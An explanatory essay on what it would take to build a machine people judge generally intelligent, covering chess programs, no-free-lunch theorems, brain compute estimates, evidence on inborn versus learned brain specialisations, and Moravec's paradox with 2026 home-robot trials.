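# The "hard problem" of AI: what it would take for a machine to look generally intelligent to humans

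## The goal of general intelligence and the two routes to it

The "hard problem" of artificial intelligence (AI), in one sense of the phrase, is the research goal of building a machine that people would judge generally intelligent. General intelligence here means competence across the wide range of tasks that people can do or learn, but not at every possible task, since no person has that either. This problem is distinct from the hard problem of consciousness, which is the philosophical question of why brain activity comes with experience at all.

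Natural selection built many abilities, biases and pieces of knowledge into brains because they helped with recurring problems, such as finding the way home. Researchers pursuing general intelligence can try to reproduce these specialisations in a machine, or they can leave most of them out, start with something closer to a blank learner, and compensate with far more computation and data. How much computation it takes to replace a given amount of inherited knowledge directly affects whether and when either approach can succeed.

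### What chess programs did not show

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using few of the abilities that people need to play the game. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had listed these in 1973 as search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Chess had looked like a short cut to general intelligence because researchers assumed that a machine would need all of them to beat the best players. Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves and replies, on the assumption that each side picks the move worst for the other, and relied on chess knowledge that its engineers had put in by hand. The AI researcher François Chollet concluded in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers learned from the project how to build a chess machine but very little about human thought. Neither the program nor the know-how carried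 over to anything but similar board games.

Some people in the field found this verdict unfair. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the critics were right, for a reason they seldom spelled out. Nobody is born knowing chess. People who play it well must have learned it, with abilities they could have used to learn many other things, so chess skill is decent evidence of general intelligence in a person. This inference depends on how the skill was acquired, so it fails for a program like Deep Blue, whose skill came from the general intelligence of its engineers.

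Chollet adds that a system can become skilled at a known task without any generality in two ways. One is to give it unlimited priors, the assumptions a learner has before it sees any data, as with Deep Blue. The other is to give it unlimited data. For example, a table could store millions of game situations, each with a good move, and look up the one closest to the current situation. With enough entries it would play almost any video game well, but it would be useless for everything else. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top professionals. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that beat it reliably, even though it played only a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Builders also use priors and data to pursue general intelligence, so a high score at one task is a poor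 guide to whether they are getting closer to it.

In practice, people judge general intelligence by the wide range of tasks that humans do. Chollet observes that octopus camouflage is complex and adaptable, yet it does not strike us as intelligence in the way that language and tool use do, because we cannot relate to it. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make a similar point about pigeons, which can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres. We don't call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, any more than we call a person intelligent for walking, because we treat both as normal abilities of the species. They also think that the habit of examining people in writing has strongly influenced how people view machine intelligence. If they are right, a machine gets credit for doing what people find difficult and may get none for normal human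 abilities, though lacking those abilities would count heavily against it.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, in one precise sense, no method is good at everything.

Their setting is search. There is a finite set of places to look, each place holds one of a finite number of values, and a "problem" is one complete assignment of values to places. A search method is a rule for choosing the next place given what has turned up so far. Only the values found in a given number of distinct looks count towards performance. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

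Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, m is the number of looks, and d is the list of values they turn up. Averaged over all possible problems, each counting equally, no method beats any other, and none beats looking at random.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is either full or empty, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible problems. A searcher may open two boxes and succeeds if either is full. Anna always opens box 1 and then box 2. Ben opens box 1 and, if it is empty, opens box 3. Anna fails only when boxes 1 and 2 are both empty, and Ben fails only when boxes 1 and 3 are both empty. Each of these happens in 2 of the 8 problems, so Anna and Ben each succeed in 6. A searcher who chooses boxes at random also averages 6. Across all eight problems, the contents of an open box carry no information about the closed ones, so no rule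 for choosing the next box can do better than another.

Now suppose that box 3 is always full in Anna and Ben's world, which leaves four problems. A searcher who starts with box 3 succeeds at the first look in all four, while one who starts with box 1 does so in only two. Performance depends on how well "aligned", in Wolpert and Macready's term, a method is with the problems it meets. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) show that all methods tie over a set of equally weighted problems if and only if shuffling the values among the places always produces another problem in the set. This condition holds when exactly one box is full, and any first look then succeeds one time in three, but it doesn't hold when box 3 is always full, because shuffling can leave box 3 empty.

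The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every conceivable problem, giving each equal weight. The problems people meet are far from that average, because the laws of physics make our world what Chollet calls a specialised environment. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that handles human tasks, but such a machine must carry assumptions that fit those tasks, and the assumptions have to come from somewhere. The theorem doesn't show how much more computing time a machine would need without them, because it counts only how many possible solutions a method tests.

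### Are people general at all?

Chollet explains how general human intelligence is by analogy with physical fitness. People's results on tests such as sprints, marathons, swimming and basketball throws correlate, so it makes sense to speak of a general factor called fitness. Yet even a very fit person cannot survive on the surface of Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. The human body is general in a limited sense, because it can do far more than life on the savanna required but can function in only a tiny part of the universe.

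Chollet thinks the mind follows the same pattern. People plan badly beyond a few years and cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of points. With a modest number of points on a flat map, people quickly find nearly the best tour. When asked for the longest tour instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks are similar in form, but only the search for a short route resembles anything our ancestors had to do. Chollet argues that if human intelligence were one instance of a universal algorithm, reverse-engineering the brain could be the quickest way to solve AI. If it is a broad but ad hoc ability, AI research has no single problem to solve and has to use human tasks as its reference point.

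Others go further and deny that "general" is the right word. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*) that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people's sense of being general is an illusion, and gave the example of chess, where we lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of moves, so "we suck at it". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the No Free Lunch point that any finite system needs some specialisation. But he wrote that brains are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program), and that such an architecture is in theory "capable of learning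 anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He found it more remarkable that people evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

LeCun and three co-authors answered at length in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people are neither universal nor general. On their account, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and a program that plays far better is no longer hard to write. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. Even if brains are, they argue, finite memory, time and attention limit us to a small fraction of possible problems, and we cannot perceive our own blind spots. They object to any definition that calls the human range of abilities general. They propose instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence",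 the capacity to learn to exceed people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by the speed of learning.

Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. Both camps accept the No Free Lunch theorem and agree that brains have limits. Carlsen's weakness next to a computer shows that humans are limited at chess, but it is little evidence against the breadth of human intelligence, since the same kind of brain also learns law and plumbing. The Turing-machine argument is too broad, because a laptop with enough memory is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody would call a laptop without software generally intelligent. Hassabis's claim depends mostly on how much counts as "enough" in his qualification, "given enough time and memory (and data)".

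A machine that could learn whatever people can learn would still meet the goal, whether or not "general" is the right word for it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue against building a single such machine. They expect a protein-folding specialist to beat any system that must also fold laundry, so they would rather build specialists and engineer how they coordinate. Their advice is about getting the highest performance on each task, and a well-coordinated set of specialists might still look general to the people who use it.

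### What a bit of knowledge is worth

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that solves any problem whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, such as opening a combination lock or proving a theorem, as long as a solution exists. The procedure needs no knowledge of the subject. This result from the theory of computation shows how much extra computation it takes to make up for missing knowledge.

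The procedure treats every possible program as a string of bits and runs them all side by side. A program ℓ bits long gets a share 2^−ℓ of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. (The shares add up to no more than the whole, provided no program's code is the beginning of another's.) Whatever the programs put out, the procedure checks. Now suppose that some program of ℓ bits would, on its own, find and verify the answer in time t. Running on a 2^−ℓ share of the machine, it will be done once the machine as a whole has worked for t ÷ 2^−ℓ, which is

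2^ℓ × t.

The general solver's running time is at most 2^ℓ times that of the program that solves the problem, where ℓ is that program's length in bits. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) stress that the factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the particular problem, so in theory one general solver nearly matches every specialist. They also stress that the factor can be enormous in practice.

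If a solution has 60 unknown bits and each trial takes one step, blind search needs up to 2^60 trials, or about 10^18. At a million trials a second, that would take about 36,500 years. Each bit correctly fixed in advance halves the maximum number of trials, so if earlier knowledge correctly fixes 40 of the bits, the search needs at most 2^20 trials, or about a million, and takes about a second. Achille and Soatto prove a more general version, in which the logarithm of the best possible speed-up from past data equals the amount of information the data share with the solution.

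The same arithmetic shows how much inherited knowledge faster computation can replace. A machine a thousand times faster makes up for ten missing bits, and a machine a million times faster makes up for twenty. Replacing all 40 inherited bits takes about a trillion times more computing. If this arithmetic were all that mattered, leaving out evolved specialisations would be hopeless for anything as complicated as human thought, because hardware gains would replace only a few bits at a time.

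The 60-bit example is a simplification, because real learning does not try every possibility blindly. The bits are like 60 switches on a lock. A searcher who gets no feedback until all of them are right faces about 10^18 combinations, but 60 trials are enough if each switch clicks when it is in the correct position. Modern machine learning falls between these cases, since its training procedure uses a measure of error to find which small changes help. A learner can also extract knowledge from data instead of inheriting it. This may take a great deal of computation, but it only has to be done once, and the knowledge can be reused on later problems. In the mathematics, a learned bit counts the same as an inherited one. Achille and Soatto's results also cover only tasks that have a reliable checker, which many human tasks lack.

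Inherited knowledge also carries a risk. If even one of the 40 fixed bits is wrong, the right answer is not among the million candidates and the fast searcher will never find it. A searcher can hedge by giving half the machine's time to the inherited guess and half to an unrestricted search. This at most doubles the search time when the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, the searcher can still find the answer, but it may take up to 73,000 years, twice as long as an unrestricted search alone. Evolution's guesses suited the problems of ancestral life, and the longest-tour puzzle shows how they can fail when the problem changes.

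Achille and Soatto note that a system with unlimited computing and no penalty for time can solve every checkable task by brute force without learning anything from them. They call such systems savants. A savant might impress anyone who saw only its answers, but Achille and Soatto judge intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, and by that standard it would look about as intelligent as Deep Blue.

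### The two routes, and the units for measuring them

The copying route reaches general intelligence by reproducing the brain's evolved specialisations. A builder can copy the brain in physical detail. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. A builder can also copy function alone, for instance by programming in a basic grasp of objects or numbers without imitating any neurons. The main difficulty is finding out what evolution built in. The compute route uses few built-in specialisations and much more computation and data, and the system learns whatever structure it needs. The two routes are ends of a scale, and Chollet points out that most intelligent systems, including people and animals, combine plenty of built-in structure with plenty of experience.

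The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Training compute is all the FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used each time the finished model works on a problem. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

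### How much computation a brain does

Joseph Carlsmith wrote that study for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He gave the most weight to an approach based on the signals between brain cells. A process inside a cell affects performance only if it changes what the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the biology.

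The numbers come from *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary that accompanied the study, Carlsmith (2020). A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. A neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. The simplest models of how an arriving spike affects the receiving neuron need about 1 FLOP per spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modeling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model. Over 10^11 neurons, this also comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

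Two parts of the estimate are less certain. Synapses change as a brain learns, and Carlsmith calls the computation needed to model this a significant source of uncertainty, though various models of it would fit in the same range. Chemical signals and other channels besides spikes might matter a good deal to how people think, but they probably add little to the total, since most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

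Other methods gave a wider range of estimates. One takes the computation engineers need to imitate part of the nervous system and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the retina, the light-sensitive tissue of the eye, at 10^9 calculations a second, which scales to between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and neural networks that predict its output imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence, because such networks may use far more computation than the task requires. Another method calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to process information.

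Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The central figure could well be off by a factor of a hundred either way. Finer timing in neural signals, or more computation within a neuron's branches, would raise it. Noise and redundancy among neurons would lower it. So would an inefficient layout, which evolution may have produced because it cannot redesign a brain from scratch. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger. The figure also estimates how much computation would be enough, and the minimum may be far smaller because a more efficient design than the brain's may be possible.

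Hardware was already in this range in 2020. A graphics processor that cost about $10,000 reached 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10^17. Still, nobody had a machine with human abilities, partly because FLOP/s measure only arithmetic, and a real system also needs enough memory and fast enough links to keep the arithmetic units busy. More importantly, 10^15 FLOP/s is the compute needed to run a mind whose software already exists. A newborn inherits part of that software, but a builder on the compute route has to create it through training, which takes compute of its own. The brain's FLOP/s figure is only a starting point for estimating that training compute, and forecasters of AI progress have used it that way.

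## Is the human brain a set of inherited skills or a general learner?

The human brain is the only accepted example of general intelligence, so anyone trying to copy it has to know how much of its ability evolved and how much each person learns. If the brain is mainly a large collection of inherited skills, a builder must find and reproduce them one by one, whereas if it is mainly one good learning method, the builder needs little more than that method and plenty of data. Most researchers accept some mixture of the two, but the proportions greatly affect how hard the job is.

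### A mind of many tools

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". This view is usually called evolved modularity. On this view, each program solves a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators. People still learn, but mostly by filling in details within these programs. The AI writer Jacob Cannell quotes Cosmides and Tooby's description in his essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, where he argues against it.

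In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought this view into AI. He described intelligence as a system of specialised, interdependent parts, many of which do internal jobs rather than solve problems in the outside world. A hunter's heart doesn't chase prey, for example, but the hunter couldn't hunt at all without it. Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would explain everything. Engineers could train neural networks on a wide range of problems, but he called such methods generic, which he thought was very different from general.

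Yudkowsky did not think that builders must copy everything in the brain. Evolution can't plan ahead, so our ancestors accumulated a great deal of complicated special-purpose machinery before it produced general intelligence. A designer can plan, and could start with a crude but complete set of parts and improve them together. But Yudkowsky worried that builders would leave out parts that look irrelevant, since they can't tell whether a part is safe to drop without knowing what it does. For example, a machine might seem not to need the brain region that recognises faces, but damage to that region is accompanied by other deficits, which suggest that it also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

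The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view by asking how an evolved brain could be general. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares brains to single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The surplus uses resources, but it lets small random changes recombine the enzymes into new networks that work. Hanson gives a toy example with electronic logic gates. Four gates are enough to produce every mapping from four inputs to four outputs, but evolution by blind variation needs a surplus, and sixteen gates provide it. He suggests that a brain likewise contains a large surplus of mental modules and some fairly simple way of searching for useful combinations. This would explain why people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and why some people who lose half their brain keep most of their abilities.

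### Why Hanson expected a century or more

Robin Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019).

Hanson said that in industry, schooling and business, most of the value lies in a great many specific tools and relatively little in the few general ones. If intelligence is like that, researchers need to make a huge number of small discoveries and shouldn't expect to make them quickly. As evidence, he noted that the best locomotive available at each date has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the most-cited academic papers account for a relatively small share of all citations, in mathematics as much as in any other field.

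Hanson based the length of the wait on a calculation he had published in 2012, which used AI researchers' estimates of how far their own specialities had come. When surveys ask about AI in general, researchers tend to answer 40 or 50 years. Hanson distrusted these answers, partly because researchers in one survey gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He thought that somebody who had struggled with the same hard problem for 20 years had a better sense of how much work was left.

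The toolbox view also made him doubt that human-level AI would arrive unexpectedly early. If it depended on a single discovery with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of it arriving next year would be 0.5%. If it depends on thousands of small discoveries, the total time is much more predictable, and the chance of finishing next year is close to zero.

This argument's weak step is its assumption that people have to find the tools themselves. A brain may well contain thousands of tools, but if a general learning method made most of them from experience, a machine with a comparable method could acquire thousands at once. Hanson said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. Language models look a lot like such an example, because they have since acquired skills from translation to programming through broadly the same training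 method.

Hanson's own account of human origins also suggests that few of the tools are specifically human. He accepts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture. He thinks people pulled ahead because modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking let them pass on what they had learned. The tools that people share with chimpanzees may be the harder part to reproduce in a machine.

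### One learning method

The argument that the brain is a general learner starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, whether an area handles sight, touch or planning. If the structure is so uniform, every area may learn in the same way.

Cannell develops this idea into the hypothesis that the brain is a "universal learning machine". On his account, people inherit a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough brain layout and a small set of simple circuits. Experience supplies everything else, including the ability to recognise faces, use language and plan. He took the then-recent success of neural networks at Atari video games as indirect support, because they used simple learning methods on fast hardware and had almost no built-in skills.

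Neuroscientists have long observed that the same regions appear in the same places, doing the same jobs, in brain after brain. He concedes that this seems to favour evolved modularity, but a general learner could also produce this pattern. The nerve from the eye arrives at the same place in everybody, so the same patch of cortex would always learn to see. The two explanations predict different results when the signals from the eye go somewhere else.

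### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) studied ferrets whose auditory cortex received visual signals as it developed. Surgery at birth had cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, and fibres from the eye had grown into it instead.

In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that respond best to the same angle sit together, and the patches for different angles meet at a point, like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues imaged four rewired animals and three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective about angles as cells in a normal visual cortex, and also formed pinwheels. But the arrangement was cruder, with larger, less regular patches and 1.1 pinwheels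 per square millimetre instead of 4.5.

The ferrets could use their rewired auditory cortex to see. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up in which researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the usual visual pathway had little effect on how well the ferrets detected lights on the rewired side. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left them largely unable to detect those lights, although they could still detect sounds.

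Makin and Krakauer deny that the experiment shows a piece of cortex changing its function. They would accept that its function had changed only if the region had a new input, did a new computation with it, and thereby changed the animal's behaviour. Noticing a light doesn't require a map of angles, so in their view the auditory cortex may have done to visual signals what it always does to sounds. The original experimenters offered a similar explanation. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the operation would have worked with the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

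Their reading still supports much of the general-learner view. If the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever they receive, someone trying to build a mind has to discover only one circuit design for both sight and hearing. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the same design would produce language or planning. The sparse pinwheels may also mean that the visual cortex inherits some features of its own, though Cannell suggests that rough surgery could explain the rewired cortex's shortcomings.

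### Reading Braille with the visual cortex

In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, a script of raised dots. To test whether this activity is just a side effect, researchers have used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disrupts a small area of the brain with magnetic pulses. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, blind readers made twice as many errors when the pulses were aimed at the visual cortex as when they were aimed into the air. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes an expert blind reader who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

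Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had taken over the work of touch. TMS pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the area that serves the reading hand, which would be odd if both areas were processing touch. The effects of TMS also spread to connected regions. Makin and Krakauer suggest instead that some touch signals reach the visual cortex in everyone, and that blindness only strengthens them.

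Experiments with sighted people fit this explanation well. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, volunteers wore blindfolds for five days. On the fifth day, TMS over the visual cortex made it harder for them to tell Braille characters apart, but the effect was gone a day after the blindfolds came off. New long-distance connections could hardly grow and disappear so fast. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* found that sighted adults who learn Braille also come to use part of the visual cortex for it, and that TMS there lowers their accuracy.

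But stronger touch signals can't easily explain everything the visual cortex does in blind people. In people born blind, it also responds to spoken language and arithmetic, according to Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*. The response is stronger for sentences with more complex grammar, and it varies with the difficulty of the arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues find Makin and Krakauer's strict definition reasonable, but they doubt that existing sensory capacities are enough to account for these results. They also describe a limit to this flexibility, which is that even in people born without eyes, the connections between visual areas keep the layout of a map of the visual field. The map seems to be inherited, but how the brain uses it depends heavily on experience.

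### Monkeys raised without seeing a face

Cosmides and Tooby list face recognition among their evolved programs. Monkeys and people have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, and these patches are in much the same places in every individual.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques that never saw a face. Their human carers wore welders' masks, played with them several times a day, and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. The researchers then scanned the three macaques' brains while they looked at pictures, and compared the scans with those of four normally raised macaques.

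By about 200 days of age, the normal monkeys all had clear face patches, while the deprived monkeys, which had never seen faces, had weak, inconsistent or no face patches. Their visual system otherwise worked. They had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand-selective areas were on average larger than the normal monkeys'. The deprived monkeys also did not look at faces more than at other things, whereas normal monkeys looked more at faces even before their face patches appeared.

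If monkeys don't inherit face patches, something else must explain why the patches appear in the same places in different monkeys. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, from the same laboratory, reports that newborn monkeys already have an orderly map of the visual field in these areas. Arcaro and colleagues propose that monkeys look straight at faces because faces matter to them, so faces keep landing on the part of the map that serves the centre of gaze, and that part comes to specialise in faces. If they are right, an inherited map and a habit of looking at faces would be enough to explain where the patches form, without an inherited template of a face.

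Three monkeys are a small sample, and the experiment doesn't show whether deprivation stopped the patches from forming or let existing ones deteriorate. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review of this work, says that the deprived monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys had seen faces, which may mean that the period for learning is limited.

Other experiments contradict the finding about where the monkeys look. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, and studies of three-week-old rhesus macaques also supported a rough inborn sense of what a face is. Monkeys could inherit a weak attraction to face-like shapes even if they don't inherit the patches, which would help explain why they start looking at faces, but the evidence for this attraction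 is mixed.

Similar doubts surround core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, number, space and agents that many psychologists think infants have from birth or very early. Psychologists test for it by showing babies events and timing how long they look. Babies a few months old tend to look longer at an impossible event, such as one solid object passing through another, which suggests that they didn't expect it. But a four-month-old has already been awake for roughly a thousand hours and could have learned what to expect, and researchers can't raise babies without objects to rule this out. Newborns have had less time to learn, so evidence from them is more convincing, but it covers fewer abilities. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, although they must learn each particular face.

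### Animals that walk within hours of birth

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks the general-learner view gives too much weight to humans, who spend an unusually long time learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Aerts, Mielke and colleagues (2023) found in *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model* that measures of piglets' gait settle within about four hours of birth. No known learning method could produce such skills from so little experience.

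Zador's best example is burrowing in deer mice, because researchers have tested it by swapping the parents. Closely related species dig burrows that differ a lot in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Arcaro's monkeys, by contrast, failed to develop a speciality without the relevant experience.

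Foals and babies follow a similar developmental timetable, but foals walk much sooner after birth because they complete more of it in the womb. Across 24 mammal species, adult brain mass accounts for 94% of the variation in the age at which walking begins, measured from conception. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that large hoofed animals such as sheep and elk are ready to run at birth because they stay in the womb longer. The circuits for walking do not mature ahead of the rest of the brain, so a foal has no special walking program that a human lacks. But a foal gets little chance to practise walking in the womb, so its wiring must come largely from inherited instructions.

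Human babies may use their long period of helplessness to learn general knowledge. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* disputes the common idea that babies are helpless because their brains are unusually immature at birth, since comparisons with other species put newborn humans in the middle of the range for brain maturity. Its title suggests that babies may spend their first months learning in a similar way to a foundation model, a large neural network that learns from a broad mass of data before anyone gives it a specific task.

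Inherited and learned abilities often depend on each other. When a young rat leaves the nest and explores an open space for the first time, cells in its brain immediately begin to mark particular locations. Zador takes this to mean that the tendency to make maps is inborn, while the maps themselves are learned. He also offers an evolutionary reason for the mixture. An animal that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will usually outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Evolution favors learning when it eventually leads to better performance, or when an animal needs information that genes can't encode because it changes within a lifetime, such as where this year's fruit trees are.

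### What fits into 750 megabytes

The instructions for whatever part of the mind is inborn have to fit into the genome. Zador used this limit to work out how detailed those instructions can be.

Human DNA has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. (Zador rounds this up to about a gigabyte.) The brain's 10^11 neurons have at least 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 in all. To say where one connection goes, you have to pick out one neuron among 10^11, and this takes

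log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits.

A full list of the connections would therefore need 37 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if DNA encoded nothing else. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and by the same method its wiring list would take about 7 kilobytes. Its genome is large enough to specify every connection, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

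A human genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. Cannell and Zador agree on this but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Cannell thinks such a small genome has room for a learning method and a rough layout but not for many finished skills. Zador replies, in effect, that short rules can specify a great deal. For example, a single rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size. He thinks the need for compression even helps, because it favours general wiring patterns that work in many situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 follow-up, turned the idea into a procedure for artificial networks in which a much smaller "genome" has to generate the wiring. It found that this compression pushes networks towards simple, reusable circuits.

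Seven hundred and fifty megabytes is too little to hold a wiring diagram of the brain but plenty for the rules behind a deer mouse's burrow, so we can't infer from the genome's size how many skills are inborn. The figure is also a rough ceiling on how much inherited information a builder taking the copying route would have to recover. That amount is small by the standards of modern software, but finding the information would be hard. Blind search becomes hopeless after a few dozen unknown bits, as the combination-lock example showed, and the genome has billions, though many have nothing to do with the brain.

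Zador also argues that it is a mistake to compare training an artificial network with a child's learning alone. A network usually starts with random connections, so training has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and experience, and we should expect it to take far more examples than a child needs.

### Moravec's paradox and the robots of 2026

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that many human accomplishments were easy for machines, while many ordinary abilities were hard. Programs could play chess or do algebra long before any robot could walk through a cluttered room. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

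Moravec's explanation, in a 1988 passage that Zador quotes, is that the parts of the brain for sensing and moving encode "a billion years of experience" of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that these abilities feel effortless, but reasoning feels hard because they are still clumsy at it. Moravec considered abstract thought "not all that intrinsically difficult". If he was right, the hardest specialisations to replace are those that people share with other animals and seldom count as intelligence.

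Zador agreed, writing in 2019 that nobody could make a machine that would build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. He doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce the intelligence of a dog or even a spider. He concluded that a machine able to do what people do would need the same design principles as a brain.

Robots soon began to load dishwashers. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a wheeled robot from GigaAI that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. Its tasks also included clearing the table and loading the dishwasher. The demonstration took place in a model apartment, although the first 100 robots had gone into household trials.

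A test by the American company Figure is more informative because it took place in 30 homes that were new to the robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. These are the company's own results on a few kinds of chore, and most adults would succeed in nearly every trial. Moravec's paradox still held in September 2026, 29 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but robots were closing the gap with people.

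The age of a skill is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) contrasts the athletic feats of the latest humanoids with their struggles over laundry. Running is a far older skill than folding towels, yet robots learned to run first. One likely reason is that homes and heaps of laundry vary much more than running tracks do. Similarly, Hanson thought in 2019 that the intelligence of insects lay largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, and that engineers could not yet match it.

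Figure's test also suggests how machines might make up for the experience they did not inherit. A version of its model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9% of trials, so the recordings raised the success rate about sixfold. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure planned to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, and that the improvement came one month into the project. This gain from data counts against Zador's claim that only a brain-like design will work. It less clearly supports learning from scratch, because the people in the films inherited the skills Moravec described. A robot that learns from their movements copies some of the results of evolution without anyone having to find out how the brain produces them.

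## Copying a brain, from worm to fly to human

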